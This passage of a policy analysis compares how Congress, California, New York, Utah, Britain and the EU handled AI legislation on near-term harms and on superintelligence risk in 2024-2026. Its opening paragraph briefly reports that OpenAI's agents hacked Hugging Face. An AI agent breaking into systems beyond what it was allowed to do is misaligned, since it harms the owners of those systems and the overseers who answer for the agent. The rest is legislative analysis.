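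Two other bills would have required a "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI system that gets out of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced theirs on 23 July, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, preferred to leave control of the switch to the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, noted that there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's safety bill or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

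Kennedy tried to save time on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody objects. Without it, when a bill has determined opponents, the majority leader has to file a motion to end debate, wait a day, and then allow up to 30 more hours. The Senate may have to do this twice, once before taking up the bill and again before passing it. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought an AI bill would otherwise be impossible before the election, and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

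Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill by objecting. He said that such an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in a program that analyses prescriptions. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy turned this down because another study could cause more delay.

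Paul objected to the bill's content, but his objection blocked the bill only because time was short. Under the ordinary procedure, Kennedy would have needed 60 senators, and Paul would have been one vote against. Even if Paul hadn't objected, the bill would still have had to pass the House in its last few days and get Trump's signature.

Democrats had less reason to hurry than their speeches suggested. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called for immediate and decisive action. But *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, an NPR report republished by the Ohio station WYSO, says Democrats appeared ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. A party that expects to win can write a stricter bill later and take credit for it. Democrats also didn't control the floor in September, so they could hardly have forced a vote then.

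By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was one on electricity costs. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

### A signature in place of a statute

Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that AI companies could police themselves and that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House. Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP describes the accord as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left open the possibility of later regulation.

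An accord suited leaders who were short of time and unwilling to oppose the president, because it needed no hearings or votes and addressed some of the same issues as the FRONTIER Act's compulsory audits. But companies can stop following a voluntary accord. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Companies might therefore find their promises harder to keep as keeping them becomes more important.

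The accord came too late to have caused the failures in September, since most House members had already left to campaign. If it discourages legislation, it will do so in 2027. But supporters of a frontier bill could also use it, because a company that has promised to let auditors in will find it awkward to argue that audits are impractical.

### The bill the Senate found time for

After the election, the Senate passed a long and disputed bill within ten days of voting to advance it. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, with most Republicans and 15 members of the Democratic caucus in favour. It would direct federal energy regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* puts the threshold at 20 megawatts.

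Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's two Democratic authors, expects data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years under the bill, $35 billion more than under current policy. His office cited a power consultancy's report for the estimate (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). How much of the money would reduce household bills depends partly on the states, which could use it to lower rates for existing customers.

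It's debatable whether this counts as a measure against a near-term harm. The same bill would speed up federal approval of power plants and data centres and loosen environmental reviews. Households might pay less for electricity, but people near new gas plants might breathe dirtier air. The Sierra Club opposed the bill, and Senator Jeff Merkley said it would bring a flood of natural gas for data centres, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Cantwell objected that it weakened the Clean Water Act and tribal sovereignty.

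The mixture also got the bill through the Senate. Republicans wanted faster permits, some Democrats wanted to protect electricity customers, and Trump called the bill a big win for American energy. Angus King, an independent who votes with the Democrats, said he disliked parts of it but called it "the bill that we can get right now". The House had until 3 January, when the new Congress begins, to pass it too.

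Those ten days of Senate time didn't crowd out a frontier-model bill, because there was no such bill with a public text, 60 likely votes and a president willing to sign it. Hawley, who wanted tests of advanced AI, was one of only two Republicans to vote against the energy bill, so support for the two causes didn't always go together.

### Chips, Nvidia and a bill that has to pass

The other measure that advanced was about China. In early December, leaders agreed to include three sets of chip export limits in the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher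 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

These limits on chip exports might slow the development of frontier models in China, which could appeal to people who fear superintelligence anywhere. They place no requirements on American developers training their own models. Some defenders of chip exports argue that shutting Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected market while it improves its chips.

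A year earlier, a milder proposal had failed at the same point in the process. The Gain AI Act would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies, and its supporters tried to attach it to the defence bill. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it. The Act needed no floor time of its own, so lack of time doesn't explain why it failed.

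The politics changed because of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In November 2026 he acknowledged an affair with a former executive of a Singapore data-centre company, a major Nvidia customer. US intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, while Huang said he never believed she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, according to Lau and colleagues. On 1 December, after nearly 12 hours of closed questioning, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

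*Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, suggests that Republican leaders also wanted to settle the terms before Democrats wrote next year's bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says that Trump would find it hard to veto a bill that paid for the war with Iran. The head of one advocacy group puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65% in the same article.

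Sponsors still had to make concessions. The Match Act would originally have banned companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but it now lets them apply for permission. Sponsors may also have shortened the ban in the Overwatch Act. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a revised version from November as permanent, while Eastland, writing in December, says it would last at least 18 months.

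Time was short even among committees interested in the same scandal. Three House committees had planned to question Huang together, but Republicans dropped the Intelligence Committee from the hearing. A spokesperson for its Republican members said this would make efficient use of the witnesses' limited time and that the committee would hold its own classified session (IBTimes Australia, *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026). Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it the best place to ask how the chips had reached China.

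Questioning Huang took little time directly from work on frontier safety. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, the House committee on China and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him, while the FRONTIER Act was pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, so the Banking Committee could not have spent that afternoon amending it. The questioning may still have drawn attention away from frontier safety, because members sit on several committees and reporters were following Huang.

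### The fight over who handles AI

In November, Democratic senators began to argue over whether AI needed its own committee. Three years after Schumer's forums, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told WFTV that people thought Congress had done nothing on AI. He proposed a select committee, a type set up for a particular purpose. He also withheld his vote for Senate leader while asking for a "day one plan" on regulation.

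Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, wanted a joint House-Senate committee. He pointed out that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, and said the chamber moved glacially compared with the risks. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Senator Mark Warner's AI proposals support Van Hollen's point about committees, since they range from government tests of frontier models to a fund for retraining workers.

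The people who would lose influence were less keen on the new committee. Ron Wyden, due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see which subjects it would take. Cruz said that removing AI from his committee and others made no sense, and pointed to bipartisan talks already under way. Cruz has an interest in protecting the Commerce Committee's territory, but he also has a reasonable argument, because the existing committees have staff who know the earlier drafts and a new one would spend its first months hiring.

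A select committee often has no power to send bills to the floor. Without that power, it could hold hearings and recommend a plan, but a standing committee would still have to approve the bill. Schumer's forums had already produced recommendations without requiring any committee to act on them. Supporters would first need to settle whether the new committee could send bills to the floor, or it could add a stage to the process without removing one.

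Schumer hadn't said where he stood when Senate Democrats re-elected him on 1 December. His spokeswoman spoke of working with the incoming committee heads, which may mean he prefers the existing system. In the House, Solender and Curi (2026) wrote in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* on 30 November that Jeffries was creating a select committee on AI. But a day later, Lau and colleagues treated the matter as undecided and cited a report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. By 4 December the Senate hadn't settled the question either.

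An AI Safety and Innovation Caucus started in the House in November with more than two dozen members from both parties. Its members didn't need anyone's approval to form it, and because a caucus has no power over legislation, it doesn't threaten any committee chair's jurisdiction. The caucus plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

### Would more time have helped?

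One way to tell whether a measure failed for lack of time or because of disagreement is to ask whether another month of floor time would have saved it. The answers below are judgements, and eight well-known cases aren't a random sample.

| Measure | Mainly about | What stopped it | Would another month have saved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, first attempt, 2024 | Near-term harm | Leaders cut down the spending bill that contained it | Yes; it passed easily the next year |
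| Bills on AI in elections, 2024 | Near-term harm | Republicans objected to limits on speech | Probably not |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill, 2024 version | Near-term harm | It left committee but didn't become law | Perhaps |
| Gain AI Act, 2025 | China | Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it | No |
| Kennedy's kill switch, September 2026 | Superintelligence risk | One senator objected | Perhaps in the Senate |
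| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence risk | No agreement to bring it to the floor | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence risk | Dispute over preemption; no support from Republican leaders | No |
| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence risk | Few members wanted a ban | No |

Lack of time was the main cause of failure in one case and may have been important in two more. The other five would probably have failed even if Congress had had no other business. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, far short of a majority in the 435-member House. Roll Call had reported in June, well before Congress ran out of time, that Democrats were divided between compromise and sweeping regulation.

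Trump's opposition explains much of Congress's record on AI safety in 2025 and 2026, but it can't explain the years before. Joe Biden's administration called on Congress to write AI policies after his executive order of October 2023, but Congress passed no safety rules for frontier models in his last 15 months as president. Even with Biden's support, bills had to pass a Republican House, and most needed 60 votes in the Senate.

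Fear of Trump doesn't fully explain Republicans' positions, either. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was retiring and no longer needed the president's endorsement, but this changed what he said about the danger more than the policy he wanted. He rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, which few of his colleagues wanted to do. He still thought that regulation should start with the industry, and that Congress could later turn some of the industry's rules into law.

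A lack of time and disagreement are hard to separate completely. Members need time to settle their differences, and a deadline can make them compromise or give them an excuse not to. Leaders may also blame the calendar to avoid annoying a bill's sponsors by saying they don't want it. When Barrasso mentions both a tight schedule and the lack of a solution, the lack of a solution is better evidence because it would still have applied in a longer session.

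None of the eight measures was clearly displaced by an AI measure against a different risk. The closest cases are the energy bill in November and the narrow data-centre bill that Johnson favoured in September. But Johnson opposed government limits on frontier development anyway, so the data-centre bill didn't displace limits that he would otherwise have taken up.

Public records could miss some of the competition between near-term harms and superintelligence risk. A senator's aide who spends the summer on data centres may never draft a bill on loss of control, and there is no record of bills that were never drafted. Rival packages can also compete for the same concession, as they did over preemption in 2026. Still, if bills on one issue had regularly kept bills on the other from reaching the floor, at least one sponsor would probably have complained publicly.

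Democrats will have more control over the agenda in January 2027, and lack of time may then better explain what they leave undone. Members were promising so many technology investigations that Hendrix and Jackson (2026) started a tracker for them in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, wants to examine Trump's cuts to research grants, the replacement of the Environmental Protection Agency's research office and the withholding of science funds. She told FedScoop that this gave the committee "a lot to cover" (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). Her three priorities for legislation are AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion, and she expects AI to be the hardest.

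## How did US states, the United Kingdom and the European Union divide their effort?

In Congress, an AI bill faces a crowded calendar, the Senate's 60-vote hurdle and, since 2025, a president who opposes strict rules for developers. It's hard to tell from Washington alone which obstacle does most to make leaders choose between near-term harms and superintelligence risk. Other governments face only some of them. If time is the main problem, a legislature that sits for most of the year should manage to act on both risks, while one that sits for a few weeks should struggle.

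### California in 2024: room for both, until the governor's desk

California's legislature has about as much time and staff as any in the United States. It is in session for nearly 210 days a year, according to CalMatters' *How does California's government compare to other states'?*. A 2021 census by NCSL, an association of state legislatures, found that only New York's legislature has a comparable staff. Democrats hold the governorship and more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, and most bills need only a simple majority.

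California legislators sent Governor Gavin Newsom 38 AI-related bills in 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). One of them, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. The legislature therefore found floor time for both present harms and catastrophic risk. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September.

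The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) reports that he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, although it lists 18. Four deal with sexual images and three with deceptive election material. Others cover digital copies of performers, AI in health insurance, and labels for AI-generated content. One bill, SB 896, touches on catastrophe by having emergency officials study AI threats to power and water systems. A federal judge struck down two of the three election laws in 2025.

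In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards even for its most basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe to act. But he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI's capabilities were heading, and he contrasted SB 1047 with the dozen or more bills he had signed on "specific, known risks".

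None of these objections is about a shortage of time. The bills Newsom had just signed may still have made the veto easier, since he could point to them when critics accused him of doing nothing. Industry influence may also explain the veto, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might develop quickly.

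Democrats had enough seats to override the veto, but California's legislature hasn't overridden one in more than 40 years. In practice, a California bill needs the governor's consent, however many legislators support it.

### Vetoed one year, law the next

Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on how the state should regulate frontier models. Their report led to SB 53, which he signed a year to the day after the veto. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and gives legal protection to employees who disclose serious dangers. Wiener had dropped the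 vetoed bill's Board of Frontier Models and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

The year's delay gave the governor expert advice he could cite and gave Wiener time to write a bill that companies found easier to accept. More floor time in 2024 would not have produced the advice or that bill.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots (programs that imitate a friend or partner) to remind children to take breaks and to respond safely to users who talk about suicide. CalMatters (2025) reports that a technology trade group came to support the bill after it was changed, while child-safety advocates who had supported it turned against it. The advocates preferred AB 1064, which, according to Tech Policy Press, would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct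 such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared that it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

He also vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he said he shared the sponsor's concerns but found the rules too broad. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* reports that he also vetoed a third bill, on warnings for digital-replica tools.

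All three AI bills that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 addressed near-term harms. How much a bill required of companies therefore predicts his decisions better than which kind of risk it addressed. He vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064, which required a lot, and signed SB 53 and SB 243, which required less.

California also returned to the subjects of Newsom's main 2025 vetoes. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Newsom had promised to develop a children's AI safety bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The workplace bill returned as SB 947, which *Punching In* (Marr, 2026) listed in June among the bills still under consideration. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, the state's labour federation sponsored the bill,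 business groups opposed it, and Newsom signed it on the last possible day.

### What California's long sessions can and can't do

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. The governor's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes several of them. Employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and companies that make synthetic genes must verify their customers and screen what they ship. The rule on synthetic genes guards against engineered pandemics, whether or not AI helps to design them.

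Another 2026 law, SB 813, sets up independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, also sponsored both versions of the No Robo Bosses Act. One legislator therefore got a law on each kind of risk through in a single session, which suggests that work on one need not come at the other's expense. But SB 813 is weaker than SB 947, which restricts what every employer may do. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813's system of assessments voluntary. A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

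California shows that a legislature with long sessions and one-party control can pass laws on both risks. Those advantages aren't sufficient, since California also had them in 2024, when the frontier bill failed. They also don't prevent a last-minute rush. Mondaq reports that legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, the last day of the session. Nobody can study that many bills in a day, so most members presumably relied on committees and party leaders. In Sacramento, a shortage of attention may more often mean that bills get little scrutiny than that they never get a vote.

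The governor can also give legislators more time by calling a special session. At his last signing event, Newsom left open the possibility of calling one on AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. He criticised Trump for not passing comprehensive federal rules, and having a rival in the White House probably makes a special session more attractive to Newsom, a Democrat who may run for president.

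### New York bargains after the vote

New York also acted on both risks, using a different kind of bill for each. Legislators put rules for companion chatbots into the 2025 state budget, a must-pass bill. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier-safety law sponsored by Alex Bores, as an ordinary bill in June 2025.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after legislators agreed to amend it in the next session to bring it closer to California's SB 53. New York governors often make this kind of deal. It let Hochul weaken the bill without vetoing it, so legislators didn't have to start over, as they did in California. The law takes effect in January 2027.

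Illinois started with near-term harms. A 2024 law bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and a 2025 law prohibits AI systems from providing therapy. Both build on the state's existing regulation of employment discrimination and professional licences, so legislators didn't need to learn how frontier models work.

### Utah: one bill for two risks, and one letter

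Utah's legislature is part-time, and its 2026 session ran from 20 January to 6 March. Legislatures in Utah's class average 160 staff, compared with 1,250 in the most full-time class, according to the Washington Citizens' Commission on Salaries for Elected Officials. Republicans control both houses of Utah's legislature and the governorship.

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), on the first day. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in nearly the same terms as the FRONTIER Act. Such a developer would also have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that children were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. The bill's definition of "covered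 risk" includes both catastrophic risk and risks to children, and the same state office would have received reports on both.

The definition of catastrophic risk closely matches the one in California's SB 53. A small legislature can make up for its lack of expert staff by borrowing a definition that a larger one has already developed. AI experts and child-safety groups also helped Fiefia, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

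Combining the two risks in one bill seemed to work at first. A House committee approved the bill unanimously, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). On the House floor, Fiefia argued for it by describing the suicide of a teenager named Adam, apparently Adam Raine. The bill also contained the catastrophic-risk rules, so the story could win votes for those too.

On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a letter calling HB 286 "unfixable", as Axios first reported. The letter gave no legal argument. According to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), days later the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, which holds it on the calendar without a vote. The House never took it up again.

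Utah's leaders gave their own reasons. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News (2026) that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time to work through it. Cullimore objected that it regulated the technology itself, while Utah's earlier AI laws had dealt with particular uses. Schultz had also said that he could understand federal concern about states legislating on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

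All of these objections are to the half of the bill that deals with catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had made an exception for child safety, so a bill with only the child protection plan might have avoided the letter. Including the catastrophic-risk provisions may therefore have caused the child protection plan to fail.

The fate of Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, makes this less certain. It dealt only with companion chatbots and had the backing of the House leadership. The House passed it by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February, eight days after the letter, so members had floor time. An early version would have made chatbots remind children every hour that they were talking to a machine. By the fifth rewrite the interval was three hours, according to Better Utah, a group that tracks bills. The Senate still rejected the bill by 15 votes to 12 on 5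 March. Even if both absent senators had voted for it, it would have been one vote short of a majority of the 29-member chamber.

Utah's short session also helped opponents of HB 286. Only 22 days remained when the White House sent its letter, so opponents just had to wait. A request for "more time" in Utah postpones a bill to the next year unless the governor calls a special session, whereas a governor's objection in February would leave six months for bargaining in California.

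Voters don't seem to have been the obstacle to HB 286. In a January poll obtained by Deseret News, more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of the bill, although polls for campaigns often describe a bill favourably. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast. Republican leaders had more reason to worry about the White House, whose goodwill they need on matters such as federal land and funding.

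### Britain has the votes but not the bill

A British government with a majority avoids most of the obstacles that legislation faces in Washington. It controls most of the House of Commons' timetable, its own members usually vote for its bills, and no president can veto them. The House of Lords can delay a bill but rarely stops one for good.

In autumn 2023 Britain acted on both kinds of risk within a week. The Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October, requires internet platforms to protect children and remove illegal content, and makes it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent. Six days later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of frontier AI, and he announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models.

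The two efforts drew on different resources. Parliament and ministers had worked on the Online Safety Act for years, whereas the summit needed diplomats and the prime minister's personal attention. The institute needed money and scientists but no act of Parliament, and without one it can't compel a company to hand over a model for testing.

More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak before the summit to complain that it shut out the people AI already affected. On the day the summit opened, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, argued in London that someone who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. Sunak reserved one of the summit's discussions for AI's effects on society, such as election interference and bias, but most of the programme was about misuse and loss of control.

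Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons in July 2024, after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for the session, mentioned such rules but didn't include a bill. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers were delaying legislation, at first to stay in line with the Trump administration and later because they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

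A broader bill would need more agreement. In the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly sent back an unrelated data bill to try to make AI companies reveal which copyrighted works they had used. Ministers had reason to expect the same fight over any AI bill, and combining frontier safety with copyright made it certain.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute dropped bias but expanded its work on other near-term harms through a new criminal misuse team, and it continued to study loss of control. The change therefore did not simply move effort from near-term harms to superintelligence risk.

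Kyle's list favours harms a security minister would recognise and leaves out subjects likely to annoy Trump's officials, who were attacking efforts against AI bias as censorship. That suggests the change had more to do with politics than with a lack of staff, though an institute with a limited number of scientists did have to leave something out.

By September 2026 the frontier bill still hadn't appeared, and an official update on AI policy that month didn't list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This went well beyond Labour's promise to regulate a few companies. A comprehensive bill would let ministers address present harms and superintelligence risk together, but they would have to settle more disputes before introducing it.

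Britain's lack of a frontier AI law is the hardest to explain by a shortage of votes. Labour had enough MPs to pass one in any year since 2024, but it used its places in the legislative programme for other bills.

### The summits change with their hosts

Bletchley was the first in a series of international AI summits. Each lasts only a few days, so the hosts have to limit the agenda. The summits cannot make law, but they show what leaders are willing to discuss together. At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI.

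South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and several governments agreed to link their safety institutes. The hosts added innovation and inclusiveness to safety as goals on the agenda.

At France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. The official themes included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Britain complained that it did not adequately address national security, and three days later renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

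Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes the Paris meeting as a move away from existential risk, and welcomes it on the grounds that resources were limited and other problems were more urgent. But much of the attention that had gone to loss of control shifted to investment rather than to near-term harms.

India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around "people, planet and progress". One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. A meeting mainly about models that only a few American and Chinese companies can build would have had limited appeal for India, which wants wider access to computing power and AI services in many languages.

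The summits are probably the clearest case of crowding out among governments, because each host replaced much of the previous agenda and the meetings didn't get much longer. Leaders lost interest in frontier risk, but specialists kept working on it. Safety institutes continued to test models, and an international panel of scientists that the Bletchley summit had commissioned published its second full report shortly before the New Delhi meeting.

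### The European Union decides once, then has to decide again

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few politicians had heard of frontier models. The proposal sorted uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It banned a few and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A company selling such software would have to check its data for bias, keep records and make sure a person could overrule the results.

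ChatGPT appeared while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the EU's AI Act. The Parliament added rules for general-purpose models, and France, Germany and Italy resisted them in November 2023, partly to protect their own start-ups. Negotiators reached a compromise that December, and the Parliament approved the law the following March by 523 votes to 46.

Under the compromise, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's 2025 code of practice includes loss of control among those risks, alongside help with weapons and cyberattacks.

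People who wanted frontier rules therefore didn't need a separate place on the agenda. They added their rules to a bill that was already in progress and that almost everyone expected to pass. The EU's negotiators could also keep working on the same proposal for almost three years, unlike members of Congress.

The Act took effect in stages, with bans applying from February 2025 and duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission would gain the power to enforce those duties with fines, and most of the high-risk duties would begin. Europe had avoided choosing between the two risks when it passed the law, but officials now had to prepare for both by the same date.

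The rules for high-risk systems needed far more people to carry out than the rules for general-purpose models. Technical committees had to write standards defining, for example, adequate checks for bias, and they missed their deadline. All 27 member states had to appoint authorities to supervise companies, and many were late. A hospital or bank in any of those countries might be using a high-risk system. The general-purpose rules mostly involve a few large developers, and one body, the Commission's AI Office in Brussels, supervises them. The office had more than 125 employees in 2025, though many worked on other things, such as research and support for industry.

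In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that the AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to begin. Some high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and others on 2 August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 as planned.

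In Europe, the rules on frontier models went ahead while protections against biased hiring software were delayed. Elections would lead us to expect the reverse. A shortage of expert staff explains it better, because it is easier for one office to supervise a dozen developers than for authorities in 27 countries to supervise thousands of companies.

Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two sets of rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both, but only one was delayed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the duties on general-purpose models were about to start when the companies wrote. Several large developers also soon promised to follow the code of practice, so a later delay would have helped them less.

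The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which start on 2 December 2026. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and the victims were easy to identify. The law gave them new protection but delayed protection for victims of biased hiring software by at least 16 months.

In this case, no sponsor of frontier rules took time from the high-risk rules, and the national authorities that weren't ready couldn't have supervised frontier developers anyway. The two sets of rules could compete more directly for staff inside the AI Office. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have made the office responsible for many ordinary AI products that developers built on their own models. That could have taken engineers away from checking developers' plans for preventing loss of control.

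### Which features matter most?

Outside pressure seems to matter more than the length of a legislative session. California's long sessions gave Wiener and McNerney repeated chances, but Britain's ministers had years and a large majority and produced no frontier bill. Utah's leaders gave way to the White House, and British ministers reportedly took it into account, whereas Newsom had more to gain from opposing it.

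Governments also tend to address frontier risk with measures that need little consent, such as a summit, a testing institute or a voluntary assessment. California and New York passed binding frontier rules after sponsors weakened them, and the EU passed its rules as part of a larger law. Five governments are too few to prove a pattern, and they aren't independent, since Utah borrowed from California's approach and New York moved towards it.

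| Government | Institutional feature | What advanced | What waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Long sessions; one party in control; the governor's veto is final in practice | Laws on deepfakes (2024), frontier transparency and chatbots (2025), and workplaces and voluntary AI assessments (2026) | Strict frontier rules, which gave way to lighter ones; stricter chatbot and workplace rules, for a year |
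| New York | A budget that has to pass; governors bargain over amendments before signing | Chatbot rules in the budget; the RAISE Act | Frontier duties, until January 2027 |
| Utah | A session of under seven weeks; a small staff; leaders who need the White House's goodwill | Deepfake bills, through at least one chamber | The joint frontier and child-safety bill; the separate chatbot bill |
| United Kingdom | Ministers control the timetable and can create an institute without a law | The Online Safety Act; testing of frontier models by agreement with companies | The bill on the most powerful models |
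| European Union | One law with staged start dates; supervision divided between Brussels and 27 member states | Powers over general-purpose models; bans on AI-generated intimate imagery | Duties on high-risk uses, until December 2027 and August 2028 |

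## Does concern about one AI risk reduce action on the other?

Many critics of superintelligence warnings think the warnings do harm by drawing attention and resources away from damage AI already does, a view known as the distraction argument. If it's right, a senator who spends a month on runaway AI has let down people denied loans by a biased program. Opponents reply that people who become alarmed about one danger from AI usually take the others more seriously too.

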